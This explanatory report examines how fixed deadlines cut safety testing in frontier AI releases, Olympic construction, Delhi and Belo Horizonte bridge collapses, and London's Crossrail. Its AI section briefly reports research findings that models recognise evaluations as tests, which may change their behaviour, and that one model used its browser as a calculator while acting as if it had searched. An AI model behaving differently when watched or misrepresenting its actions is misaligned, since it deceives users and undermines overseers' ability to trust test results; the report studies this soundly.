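# How fixed deadlines affect safety testing in frontier AI releases and data centre construction

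## What a fixed date does to testing

A fixed deadline is a date that the people doing the work cannot change, or believe they cannot change. In most projects, the finish date can move if the work runs late. The review *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) describes the project management triangle, a rule of thumb from the 1950s that relates schedule, cost, scope and quality. If the work runs late and the schedule is fixed, the project must spend more, deliver less or deliver something worse.

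Testing is easy to cut when the date is fixed, because a product that had half its planned tests looks the same on opening day as one that had them all, although the people responsible for it know less about it. This matters a good deal for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), because tests before release supply much of the evidence on whether a model is dangerous. The risk is more familiar in the data centres that run those models, which are large electrical plants with people working inside them.

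### Who can move the date

Deadlines differ in who has the power to change them.

| Source of the date | Example | Who can move it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An outside event | The opening ceremony of an Olympic Games | The event's organisers, very rarely; never the builders |
| A contract | The handover date in a data centre lease | Both parties by agreement, usually at a price |
| A law or political order | The US target of 4 July 2026 for new nuclear reactors | The legislature or government behind it |
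| A company's own announcement | The launch date of an AI model | The company's management, at any time |

The definition includes the words "or believe they cannot change" mostly to cover dates the company sets itself. A chief executive can postpone a launch with one email, but a tester several levels down has no such power and must plan as if the date were fixed.

Formal deadlines can also be less binding than they seem. In 1871 British Columbia agreed to join Canada on condition that a railway reach the west coast by 1881. Workers drove the last spike in 1885, after an economic depression and political changes (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994, *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*).

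Sometimes a team with a fixed release date can still change what it releases. A software team can move an unfinished feature to the next release, and *Reviewing Literature on Time Pressure in Software Engineering and Related Professions* (2017) hypothesizes that soft deadlines of this kind reduce or even erase the effects of time pressure. An AI model is harder to divide. The developer can hold back a feature such as web browsing, but everything it does release runs on the whole model.

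### Where testing sits in the sequence

Developers build a large AI model in stages. First, in pretraining, computers spend weeks or months adjusting a neural network until it predicts text well. Further training, much of it on graded answers and tasks, turns the network into an assistant that follows instructions. Pre-deployment evaluation then tests the model's dangerous abilities (such as helping someone make a biological weapon), its behaviour, and the safeguards around it. The developer's staff run most of these tests, but outside testers sometimes also get access.

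Many developers have published a safety framework, a policy that links levels of risk to required safeguards, and they compare test results with it before deciding whether to release a model. A release gate is a condition that must be met before release, whatever the date. Developers normally publish a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. They open access either to everyone at once or through a staged release, which starts with a few users and adds more as evidence accumulates.

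Testers can start on unfinished versions of a model, but later training may change its behaviour, so they have to repeat at least some of the work on the final version. Risk can also begin before the public launch, because staff may use the model inside the company first. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, calls for a risk assessment before that internal use too.

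Data centre construction follows a comparable order. The builder secures land, permits and a grid connection, prepares the ground, puts up the shell, and then installs transformers, switchgear, backup generators and cooling. Inspectors check structural, electrical and fire-safety work along the way. Commissioning, the testing of the finished building's systems before handover to the customer, starts with single machines and moves on to whole systems. It typically ends with an integrated test, in which engineers put a dummy electrical load on the building, cut the grid supply, and check whether batteries, generators and cooling take over as designed.

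The most informative tests of both AI models and data centres need a finished or nearly finished system, so they come last. When the deadline is fixed, every earlier delay leaves less time for them.

### The arithmetic of a late start

A 40-week plan might have 32 weeks of building followed by 8 weeks of testing, with a fixed date at the end. If building overruns by 15%, or 4.8 weeks, testing is cut by 60% to the remaining 3.2 weeks, even though nobody decided to cut it by that much.

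In general, the share of testing lost equals the percentage overrun in building multiplied by the ratio of planned building time to planned testing time. Here that ratio is four, so each percentage point of overrun removes four percentage points of testing, and a 25% overrun leaves none. The same percentage overrun removes a larger share of testing when testing is a smaller part of the original plan.

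A team in this position will usually try schedule compression, which means fitting the planned work into less time by overlapping, shortening or dropping steps. Even overlapping has a drawback, because the team then tests something that is still changing. The alternative is to plan a schedule reserve in advance, leaving spare time between the expected end of the work and the deadline. If the deadline in the example were four weeks after the planned finish, the same overrun would shorten testing by only 0.8 weeks, or a tenth. Kuutila and colleagues describe a large software company where teams with blocks of unallocated time in their development cycle kept to schedule better and met their release dates.

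The same review gives some reason to think the arithmetic describes real projects. Across the literature, time pressure appeared to be most common in quality assurance, which includes testing and code review. In one survey of 226 people about software reviews, respondents named time pressure as an obstacle 75% of the time, more often than any other.

### What fewer tests can rule out

If a tester runs *n* independent trials and the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When no failures occur, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a clean run less likely. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Drug safety researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion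 in the medical literature to 1975, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper, recommends it for samples larger than 30.

After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If testers work at a steady rate, the 60% cut leaves time for 400 trials, and the bound rises to 0.75% even if all of them are clean. These bounds are how high the failure rate could be without the tests having detected it, though the actual rate might be zero. For a model that holds a million conversations a day, the bound rises from 3,000 failures a day to 7,500.

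That calculation understates the effect of shortening the test, because it assumes that useful trials begin on the first day. If the testers need two weeks to build their tools and learn the system, the full plan has six productive weeks and the shortened one has 1.2, a loss of 80%. They run 200 trials instead of 1,000, and the bound is 1.5%.

It also assumes that testers know what they are looking for. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing as species discovery. Each kind of failure is a species, and the remaining risk is the chance that the next test finds a new one. The rare kinds already found provide almost all the information about those still hidden. A standard estimate of the remaining risk, which goes back to Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 1,000 tests have found ten such kinds, the next test has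 about a 1% chance of finding a new one. Rare kinds tend to appear late, so a test period that ends early misses them disproportionately. Failures found in the final days still need a fix and a retest, and a team with a single week, as OpenAI's testers reportedly had for GPT-4o in 2024, has very little time for that.

Williams and colleagues wanted to determine whether any new kind of misbehaviour had appeared in a sample of roughly 700,000 items of real use of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For a known failure with a perfect detector, 3/*n* would give a bound of about 0.0004%. They assumed instead that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. These assumptions raise the threshold to about 0.003%, or roughly 20/*n*, which makes it nearly seven times higher for failures nobody has thought of yet than for a known failure with a perfect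 detector.

None of this helps if the tests are poor. Williams and colleagues list the usual faults of tests on AI models: they cover too few situations, their prompts differ from those of real users, and models can often recognise them as tests, which may change how the models behave. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 judge transcripts of its own work, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of those from real use.

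They instead took past conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared this simulation with OpenAI's existing sets of deliberately difficult prompts in 13 cases where the real rate of some misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7, about as often as chance. Another month of running the same prompts would mainly have measured the misbehaviour rate on those prompts more precisely, which would have done little to help predict the rate in real use.

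For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. It is also likely to miss very rare failures, since one that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

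Better statistics can estimate some of the risk that a small test misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets hold hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in use answer billions a day. The researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer to each question, even where the model would usually refuse, and then extrapolated from the worst questions in a small set to the worst in a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same distribution, which a rushed team has trouble checking. A short period of good tests may well be more useful than a long period of bad ones, so the length of a test period is only a rough measure of how much a deadline has harmed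 testing.

### Why the building runs late

An overrun of 15% is not a pessimistic assumption. Kuutila and colleagues cite research in which 60–80% of software projects overran. One explanation is the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict how one's own project will go from its plan instead of from how similar projects went. The psychologists Kahneman and Tversky gave an early account of it in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). A planner who makes this mistake imagines the steps and adds up the time they should take. But a building finishes on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather is good. Each setback is unlikely, but ten independent risks of 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one occurs, and people are bad at estimating this by intuition.

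According to Kahneman and Tversky, adding a margin for slippage rarely fixes this, because the corrected figure stays too close to the original. *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) gives the example of NASA's Apollo programme. NASA's leadership criticised its cost engineers for a $10 billion estimate that assumed everything would work, and the engineers raised it to $13 billion. The leadership then raised it to $20 billion, and Apollo came in on budget.

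Buehler and colleagues measured the fallacy in a survey of 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses. On average, the students expected to need another 33.9 days but took 55.5. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had given as their best estimate. When asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted 48.6 days on average, and fewer than half finished by their own worst-case date. These averages slightly understate the delay because they leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. A 64% overrun would use up the testing time in the 40-week example more than twice over, though a student thesis is a loose guide to a construction site.

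Students who predicted they would take longer did tend to take longer, with a correlation of 0.77, so the error was mostly a shift in one direction, which a planner can correct for. In a later experiment, the same researchers told some participants to connect their past experience with their prediction, and the optimism disappeared. Flyvbjerg has since developed the idea into reference class forecasting, which bases a project's estimate on the record of similar finished projects.

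In a separate classroom survey, students reported finishing 68% of their projects later than they had expected, but 73% on the day of the deadline. People often finish later than they predict but still mostly meet their deadlines. Buehler and colleagues did not look at what the students gave up in the final days to meet the deadline, which is what matters for testing.

Some low estimates are deliberate. Flyvbjerg distinguishes optimism bias, a sincere and systematic underestimate of time, cost or risk, from strategic misrepresentation, a deliberate underestimate made to win approval or funding. A consultant told him about asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

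Sincere optimism and deliberate misrepresentation are hard to tell apart from outside, because both produce the same low estimate. Flyvbjerg once argued that deliberate distortion was the better explanation for large projects. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo replied that repeated overruns don't prove deceit, since experts may fail to learn from them. Flyvbjerg and Kahneman later agreed that both occur, and that optimism dominates when the stakes and political pressure are low, while misrepresentation plays a larger part as they rise.

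The remedy depends on whether the planner made an honest mistake or understated the schedule to get the project approved. A sincere planner who sees the record of similar projects may well move the date or add a reserve. A planner who understated the schedule already knows that record and could foresee, from the day the date was fixed, that testing would be short of time. In that case, better forecasting will not help unless someone independent of the project has to approve the forecast.

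### What time pressure does to software work

Software engineering has the largest body of research on time pressure, and its results are mixed. Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured outcomes statistically, nine found that time pressure lowered quality and three found that it raised quality, although in two of the three the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On efficiency, seven papers found that people got more done per hour under pressure, two found that pressure helped up to a point and then hurt, and two found that it reduced efficiency. The reviewers conclude that small to medium pressure is good for efficiency. They also suspect that quality drops mainly because people have, or use, less time.

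In one experiment in the review, software testers working by hand under time pressure each found fewer defects but more per hour. The experimenters calculated that pooling the work of several hurried testers would find 71% more defects for the same total effort, though someone would have to sort out the duplicates. So a manager who loses weeks can make up for some of the loss by adding testers, at least where the work can be split among people working in parallel, which isn't the case for the integrated test of a data centre.

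Results from real projects are weaker than those from experiments. *Racing Against the Clock* (Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia, 2025) followed eight open-source projects through 371 scheduled releases. It tracked technical debt, the shortcuts in code that make later work harder, using an automated tool that measured the debt in minutes needed to fix it. The debt clearly rose as release dates approached in half the projects and showed no significant change in the others, and the study found no evidence that the deadlines caused the rise. Users and developers filed a burst of new problem reports after 85% of the release dates of Home Assistant, a home automation program, but that could reflect many people trying a new version at once as easily as rushed work. Open-source deadlines are also soft, since an unfinished change can usually wait for the next release.

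*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) tested a model by the researcher Robert Austin in which making unrealistic deadlines more common can stop developers from taking shortcuts. Two developers each face an unrealistic deadline with probability *p*, and can either admit to being late or take a hidden shortcut and appear to be on time. A developer who is late while the other is on time loses *C* in reputation. A single shortcut makes both lose *Q*, because poor software reflects on everyone. If the other developer is honest, admitting a delay has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*C*, against *Q* for the shortcut. The model therefore predicts a shortcut at every unrealistic deadline when *p* is below 1 − *Q*/*C*, and none when it is above, because a late developer looks less bad when the other is likely to be late too.

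In two laboratory experiments with German students, one with abstract choices and one with real programming tasks, students took fewer shortcuts when unrealistic deadlines were common enough. The probability of an unrealistic deadline had to be higher than the 0.5 that the theory predicted for the experiment's payoffs. Basten and colleagues read this as evidence that time pressure can help quality. Under the formula, lowering *C*, the personal loss from admitting a delay, also lowers the threshold, which would be a gentler way to reduce shortcuts.

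Austin's developers can report that they will be late and then finish late, which an immovable deadline does not allow. A tester working to a fixed opening or launch can still report that the tests are unfinished, but the report will only make a difference if someone else has the authority and the willingness to hold the product back.

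## The Olympic Games: projects whose date cannot move

Builders working on an Olympic Games cannot postpone the opening. The International Olympic Committee (IOC), which runs the Games, usually chooses a host city about seven years ahead, and by then it has already set the date of the opening ceremony. The host also guarantees to pay for any cost overrun. Olympic projects are among the clearest examples of how a fixed date affects the rest of a project, most visibly by raising its cost.

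### How far the Games overrun

The best-known figures on Olympic cost overruns come from a series of studies at the University of Oxford. The latest, *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024), covers all 34 Summer and Winter Games from 1960 to 2024 and gives a cost overrun for the 23 where one could be calculated. The overrun is the percentage by which the final cost, adjusted for inflation, exceeded the estimate in the city's original bid. If a city bid $5 billion and spent $10 billion, the overrun is 100%.

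The cost figures include staging the Games, such as technology, staff and security, and building the venues, the athletes' village and the media centre. They exclude roads, railways, airports and hotels, which often cost more than the Games themselves.

All 23 Games overran. The mean overrun was 159% and the median 118%. Montreal 1976 accounts for much of the gap between the two, with an overrun of 720% that took 30 years to pay off. Without Montreal the mean falls to 134%. Budzier and Flyvbjerg compare the Games with other large projects:

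| Project type | Projects | Mean cost overrun | Share on or under budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear waste storage | 23 | 238% | 9% |
| Olympic Games | 23 | 159% | 0% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 3% |
| IT | 5,403 | 73% | 59% |
| Buildings | 310 | 52% | 29% |
| Stadiums | 51 | 32% | 25% |
| Roads | 2,250 | 16% | 42% |

The Olympic cost overrun figures are more likely to be too low than too high. In July 2016, a month before the Rio de Janeiro Games, *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (Flyvbjerg, Stewart and Budzier, 2016) put Rio's overrun at 51%. The 2024 study puts it at 352%, and Rio's organisers had still not published final accounts. The 115% overrun for Paris 2024 is also based on an estimate made before the Games.

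The result also depends on which costs are counted. The researcher Holger Preuss found that every organising committee since 1972 had balanced its budget, but his finding excluded the cost of venues. In 2023, Preuss and a co-author used wider sources and concluded that all Games overrun their budgets.

### How much of this is due to the date

Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest that the overruns may be so high because both the date and the scope are fixed. On most large projects, managers who run into trouble can open later or build less. Olympic organisers can only spend more, since the IOC and the sports federations decide the events together and pay for none of the overrun.

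This is plausible, but the data cannot settle it, because every Games in the sample had a fixed date. Overruns also ranged from 2% at Beijing 2008 and Pyeongchang 2018 to 720% at Montreal, and a constraint they all shared cannot by itself explain that range. Nuclear waste stores have no fixed opening date, and they overrun by more than the Games do.

The comparison with stadiums is more helpful, because much of what an Olympic host builds is stadiums. Stadiums have a mean overrun of 32%, which suggests that the Olympics, not the buildings, are the problem. But the Olympics are unusual in several ways, and Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, list the fixed date as one of six causes. The others are that hosts can almost never back out, that they must cover every overrun, that the specifications leave almost no slack, that planning takes seven to eleven years, and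 that nearly every host is a beginner.

Low bids also contribute to the overruns. The Oxford researchers measure from the bid, so a city that understates its costs to win (strategic misrepresentation) will show a large overrun even if construction goes well. Budzier and Flyvbjerg cite research on how the IOC pressed Tokyo's organisers to publish budgets below experts' forecasts. The fixed date probably explains why hosts keep paying better than it explains why the final cost is so far above the bid.

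### Delhi 2010: a footbridge built in a hurry

Some hosts run out of time as well as money. Delhi was due to open the Commonwealth Games, a multi-sport event mainly for former British territories, on 3 October 2010. Twelve days earlier, a 95-metre footbridge under construction outside the main stadium collapsed. The collapse injured at least 27 workers, according to Business Standard's *Foot-overbridge collapses near main CWG venue*.

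The Delhi government appointed a two-member panel to investigate. The bridge's deck hung from an arch on steel bars, and the panel found that a joint connecting the bars to the deck had failed. The likely cause was an uneven load above the permitted level. As NDTV reported, the panel found fault with several parties:

- The contractor had devised its own method of construction and had not obtained approval for it.
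- The public works department had failed to supervise the work.
- Nobody had done a detailed design of the joint for uneven loads, although the panel considered the design in order otherwise.

The panel also blamed the contractor for working "in a great hurry", according to unnamed officials who described the report to journalists. *No sub-standard material used in foot overbridge*, a news agency report, says the panel found no sign that anyone had skimped on materials. The panel's findings on this bridge therefore point to haste, poor supervision and a gap in the design, and do not support the idea that corruption brought it down. Haste and the missing approval are hard to separate, since getting approval takes time.

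The hurry was avoidable. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit of XIXth Commonwealth Games* (2011) records that Delhi won the Games in November 2003. According to The Hindu, a separate government committee found that very little happened from the end of 2003 to the end of 2006, and that this delay compromised every later stage. The contractor sent the drawings for the bridge's suspension system to the manufacturer in April 2010, less than six months before the opening.

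India's state auditor went further, writing in a passage quoted by The Hindu that unexplained delays had led to an "artificial or consciously created sense of urgency". The auditor was describing the Games as a whole, not the footbridge. A tight deadline can benefit people who want the normal controls on contracts relaxed, because an emergency gives officials a reason to relax them.

### Belo Horizonte 2014: an overpass that had already missed its date

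The link to the deadline is weaker for an overpass in Belo Horizonte, Brazil, that fell onto a road in use on 3 July 2014, during the football World Cup. Two people died and 23 were injured, according to *Vereadores reunirão todos os envolvidos para debater queda do viaduto* (2014), a notice from the city council (Câmara Municipal de Belo Horizonte). The city had planned to finish the work by March 2013. The New Daily's *Two dead in World Cup collapse* (2014) lists the overpass among the many transport projects that were not ready for the tournament.

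Figueiredo (2018), in *Projeto estrutural*, summarises the most detailed account of the causes, an engineering analysis from 2017. On the day of the collapse, workers removed the temporary props, and the overpass had to carry its own weight. One pillar punched about six metres down through its foundation block. The block should have held 3,200 tonnes, and the structure's own weight put only about 2,200 tonnes on it. The engineers concluded that the deck had broken first and thrown extra load onto the pillar.

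The engineers put most of the blame on how the overpass was built. The builders had made openings in the top of the deck that belonged in the bottom. They had also failed to fill all the ducts around the steel cables with grout, so the cables did not bond properly with the concrete. The foundation block had no steel reinforcement against punching, but the engineers did not consider this the main cause.

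Figueiredo's summary does not attribute the collapse to haste. The Nation's *Deadly World Cup Legacy Continues as Overpass Collapses in Brazilian Host City* presents it as a result of the rush to prepare for the tournament, a rush in which nine construction workers had already died. In TRT-3's *O povo e o viaduto* (2014), an opinion piece on a labour court's website, a columnist suspected corruption. He claimed that the structure had too little steel and asked where the money saved on it had gone. Neither article offers engineering evidence. A crew that is sixteen months late may well skip the grouting to save time, but a crew could also skip it out of carelessness, even when ahead of schedule.

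The collapse does show that the city clearly mishandled a test. Removing the props is the first real test of whether a bridge can hold itself up, and they were removed while traffic passed underneath. A commuter bus driver was among the dead. Closing the road that day would have protected the public whether or not the builders were in a hurry.

### London 2012: a year in hand

London had almost exactly as long to prepare as Delhi. It won the 2012 Games in July 2005, seven years before they opened. The Olympic Delivery Authority, the public body in charge of construction, started early and finished the main venues about a year before the opening ceremony. The organisers spent much of that year on test events, real competitions held partly to find out what did not work. Even if a venue had been three months late, they would have had time to test it.

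This schedule reserve was expensive. London's bid included a contingency of 4.3%, but the real overrun was 76%. Two years after London won the Games, the government roughly doubled the budget and included a contingency of about £2.7 billion. The final cost was slightly below this new budget, and the organisers announced that the Games were under budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues call this claim false because the final cost should be compared with the bid. For the builders, though, it mattered most that the money was available before they needed it.

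The authority also kept control of safety by writing its own health and safety standard into its contracts, so a contractor running late could not choose a quicker, riskier method on its own. In Delhi, the contractor chose such a method without anyone's approval.

London's Olympic Park was finished a year early, and no worker died building it. The absence of deaths is weaker evidence than it sounds, because luck could explain it much more easily than the early finish. The work took around 80 million hours, or some 40,000 years of full-time work, and British construction at the time had slightly more than two deaths a year for every 100,000 workers. A builder with an average safety record would have expected about one death on a project of this size and had roughly a 40% chance of none.

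### Tokyo 2020: the date moves

In March 2020, the IOC and the Japanese authorities postponed the Tokyo Games by a year because of the covid-19 pandemic. Flyvbjerg and colleagues write that the disruption added billions of dollars to the cost. Until then, the mean delay in the Oxford data had been zero. Budzier and Flyvbjerg now give it as 0.34%, which equals a single delay of about 12% averaged over 34 Games.

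Even an Olympic date can move for a strong enough reason, as it did for Tokyo. But the Tokyo Games were postponed because holding them had become impossible, and the organisers did not have to admit to a mistake. An organiser with an unfinished stadium would have to ask for a postponement and take the blame, and no Games since 1960 has opened late for that reason.

A host can also withdraw if it does so early enough. Denver, the only city to abandon an Olympics after winning the bid, gave up the 1976 Winter Games in 1972. The Australian state of Victoria cancelled the 2026 Commonwealth Games in July 2023, after the reported cost rose from A$2.6 billion to A$6–7 billion.

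### Reference class forecasting

London's planners got a realistic budget two years late. Reference class forecasting, Flyvbjerg's remedy for the planning fallacy, is meant to produce one at the start. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), which Flyvbjerg wrote for an investigation into a late and expensive tram line, describes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a group of finished projects that resemble the new one. This is the reference class.
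2. Work out by how much each of them missed its estimate, and put the results in order.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, read off the matching uplift (the percentage to add to the estimate), and adjust it if the new project is clearly more or less risky than the others.

The median of the 23 Olympic cost overruns is 118%, from Sarajevo 1984. If a future host resembles past ones, adding 118% to its bid leaves a 50% risk of going over. To cut the risk to 20%, the host would need to add 273%, the 80th percentile, which falls between Barcelona 1992 at 266% and Lillehammer 1994 at 277%.

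For a $5 billion bid, the first uplift gives a budget of $10.9 billion and the second about $18.7 billion. The 10–15% contingency that hosts typically set aside would give a budget of at most $5.75 billion.

A team with a large budget may spend all of it. Budzier and Flyvbjerg describe how funders of other megaprojects address this with three cost figures. The funder checks that the project is still worth building at a cost with a 20% risk of overrun, sets the budget at a cost with a 50% risk, and gives the delivery team a lower target with a 70% risk. For the Olympics, that target would be 72% above the bid.

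Optimism can return in the third step, because every host can think of reasons why its Games will be different. The Edinburgh report therefore recommends requiring objective evidence before anyone lowers an uplift. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a longer version of the procedure, in which planners first guess where their project will fall and then move the guess towards the average of the class. The less reliable such guesses have been, the further they move it. Suppose the average overrun is 120%, the planners guess 20%, and past guesses had a correlation of 0.4 with the results. The corrected forecast is 120 − 0.4 × (120 − 20), or 80%.

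The British government adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004. According to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), road projects needed a 45% uplift to bring the risk of an overrun down to 10%.

The main criticism of Flyvbjerg's work in this area concerns the estimate it measures from. The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have argued that projects change a lot after the first estimate, so measuring from it makes ordinary changes of scope look like bias or deceit. Flyvbjerg and several co-authors replied that the right baseline is the estimate decision-makers had when they chose to build, and that a good forecast would have allowed for changes of scope because they are so common.

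The reply is convincing for setting a budget, because a city has to pay for the extra work whatever the reason for it. The critics have a stronger case about causes, because a list of overruns does not show which ones came from a decision to build something bigger.

The small number of past Games is a more practical problem. The 273% uplift depends heavily on a few expensive Games, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues find that Olympic overruns follow a pattern in which the record will eventually be broken. A host that accepts a 20% risk of exceeding its budget has no good way of knowing how large the excess could be.

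Planners can use the same method for schedules, but they would need to know when each venue was ready and how many weeks were left to test it. Opening dates alone might wrongly suggest that the Games need no schedule reserve, since 33 of the 34 opening ceremonies since 1960 were on schedule. The Oxford studies are about cost and do not provide a record of venue completion and testing time.

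## Crossrail and Berlin airport: testing squeezed against an announced opening

Unlike Olympic organisers, who can hardly ever move their opening, the owners of a railway or an airport can postpone theirs, but they may refuse to until very late. Crossrail, a railway under central London, was due to open on 9 December 2018, and the company building it postponed the opening 100 days beforehand. Berlin Brandenburg Airport was due to open on 3 June 2012, and its management postponed the opening 26 days beforehand. Crossrail opened nearly three and a half years late, and the airport more than eight years late.

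### How December 2018 became fixed

Crossrail runs from Reading and Heathrow in the west to Shenfield and Abbey Wood in the east, and includes 26 miles of new tunnel. The Department for Transport (the national ministry) and Transport for London (TfL, the city's transport authority) sponsored the project, and a TfL subsidiary, Crossrail Ltd, managed the construction. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending auditor, investigated the delay in *Completing Crossrail* (2019).

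Crossrail's opening dates came from a 2010 government spending review, which cut the budget from £15.9 billion to £14.8 billion. Part of the saving came from moving the full opening from May 2018 to December 2019, because a longer timetable needed less contingency money. The central section would open first, in December 2018.

Over the next eight years, other decisions came to depend on that date. The sponsors and the company had made it public, and Crossrail's new chair later told Parliament of an "extreme commitment within the project" to meeting it. Executives' pay was also tied to it. *Derailed* (2019), an investigation by the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the Mayor, describes a long-term bonus scheme with the openings of successive parts of the line as its milestones for 2018–19. The company refused to pay those bonuses when the openings were delayed.

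Crossrail Ltd also planned its staffing around the date. During 2018 it cut its planning, risk and contract teams because it expected to finish in December, and it disbanded its audit and assurance committee. The company thereby lost many of the people who could have warned it that the date was wrong. By spring 2019 it was trying to rebuild a risk team that was down to one person.

### Testing a railway while building it

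In 2015, with several contracts already late, Crossrail Ltd set a new schedule of milestones for each contractor to reach so that the line could open in December 2018. The National Audit Office found that the schedule's assumptions bore little resemblance to the progress contractors had made. When the work fell behind, the company revised the schedule, and the gap between planned and actual progress temporarily disappeared from the charts. At Paddington station in December 2017, contractors had completed 81% of the work against a planned 94%. A revision in January 2018 brought the two figures into line, but by March the station was behind again.

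The company knew that the schedule was not a forecast. In February 2018 its programme director told the sponsors that the schedule was "intended to drive behaviour", and that the main contractors' own programmes, combined, would finish in 2020. Even that estimate was more than a year too early.

Construction delays steadily reduced the time for dynamic testing, in which engineers run real trains under the new signals. Crossrail's trains have to switch between three signalling systems along the route, so these tests needed an electrified tunnel, working trackside equipment, and compatible software on the train and beside the track. In October 2017 a transformer connection failed, so Crossrail Ltd could not electrify the tunnel as planned, and dynamic testing slipped by three months.

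By early 2018 little time was left for the tests needed to show that the railway could run safely. Crossrail Ltd responded by alternating periods of testing and construction. Testing early was sensible because it would give engineers longer to fix any software faults they found. But the software was too immature for the tests to reveal much, and construction crews lost time in the tunnels and stations while the trains were running. The main programme of dynamic testing began in January 2019, 11 months late. By March the testers had completed 116 tests against a target of 270.

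Suppose each week of testing during construction delays the building work by *d* weeks, and a share *v* of the results remains valid once the system is finished. Testers will have to repeat the rest. Each week of early testing then saves *v* weeks of later testing, so it brings the opening forward only if *v* is greater than *d*. If ten weeks of early tests delay construction by five weeks and only a fifth of the results remain valid, the tests save two weeks later on, and the railway opens three weeks later than it would have without them.

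The calculation leaves out the value of finding faults early, which can be large when a fix takes months. It also suggests which tests are worth doing early. Engineers can test a finished pump or radio in a corner of the site without delaying anyone, and the result will probably remain valid. But running a train on provisional software through a half-built tunnel keeps many people from their work, and later changes to the software or equipment may invalidate the results. The Department for Transport's own review, *Lessons from transport for the sponsorship of major projects* (2019), recommends testing progressively where possible, so that defects do not all appear at the end.

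Crossrail's repeated testing continued well after the original opening date. The trade publication Railway Technology described engineers using one version of the signalling software while preparing to test a later one. Tests had found defects and missing functions, so trial running of the full timetable would need yet another version. Engineers have to repeat at least some of the old tests on each new version, much as developers do after training an AI model further.

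Adding testers did not solve the problem. Siemens, which was installing the communications and control equipment, had planned for about 30 technicians to move from station to station. But the stations ran late, and many needed testing at about the same time. In August 2018 Siemens needed 144 technicians but had 88, and further installation delays left less equipment ready to test. By October it needed 160. The contract's forecast cost rose from £116 million in April to £139 million in December.

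### What the progress reports said

The sponsors had an independent reviewer, the engineering firm Jacobs, with staff embedded in Crossrail Ltd. The London Assembly compared its warnings in 2018 with what the people overseeing the project heard at about the same time:

| Month | Jacobs's assessment | What others heard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January | Significant risk to the handover in July, and possibly to the December opening | Crossrail's board: 90.1% complete and slightly ahead of plan |
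| March | Virtually no spare time in the schedule, and a high risk of missing the opening | The Mayor: the central section was "on target" |
| April | A high risk of missing the opening | TfL's board: Crossrail Ltd was "resolutely focused" on December |
| June | A high risk of a late or substandard opening | The Mayor: an assessment of readiness would follow in July |

The Assembly concluded that the sponsors had largely missed or ignored Jacobs's advice. Its own evidence supports a slightly milder criticism, because it shows that ministry officials had read the warnings. They asked in January when they should start considering contingency options, remarked in March on how stark Jacobs's assessment was, and discussed a possible delay in June, but they did not change the opening date.

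The Assembly published emails in which TfL's commissioner, Mike Brown, removed passages about the tight schedule from draft briefings to the Mayor. TfL denied the Assembly's charge that Brown had watered the warnings down (Railnews, *Report says Crossrail warnings were 'watered down'*, 2019). Crossrail's former chair says he told the Mayor on 26 July that the line would miss its December opening, but the Mayor says the company was still committed to that date.

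The 90.1% figure was misleading even if everyone reported it in good faith. According to the Department for Transport's later review, *Sponsoring a Major Project* (2024), the indicators measured tunnelling and other civil engineering reasonably well, but nobody had identified all the work needed to make the systems function together. If a project has finished 90 of 100 known tasks and another 20 are missing from the list, it is 75% complete. One interviewee's rule of thumb was that the last 5% of the effort takes 20% of the time.

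Outside reviewers also failed to foresee the scale of the delay. The government's Infrastructure and Projects Authority gave Crossrail fairly favourable ratings in 2015 and 2017, and Crossrail Ltd commissioned external reviews of its schedule in 2017 and 2018. A reviewer who checks progress against an incomplete list of tasks will probably make the same mistake as the people who wrote the list.

### The delay and the final bill

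Crossrail Ltd announced on 31 August 2018 that the central section would not open until autumn 2019. By early 2019 it could not give any opening date. The Independent reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found it "staggering" that the company had still believed in July 2018 that the section could open that December.

The central section opened on 24 May 2022 as part of the Elizabeth line. Bond Street station followed in October, and the full peak timetable began in May 2023. Ten months before the opening, the National Audit Office's *Crossrail* (2021) put the forecast cost at £18.9 billion, 28% above the 2010 budget. The trains and their depot cost about £1.1 billion on top of that.

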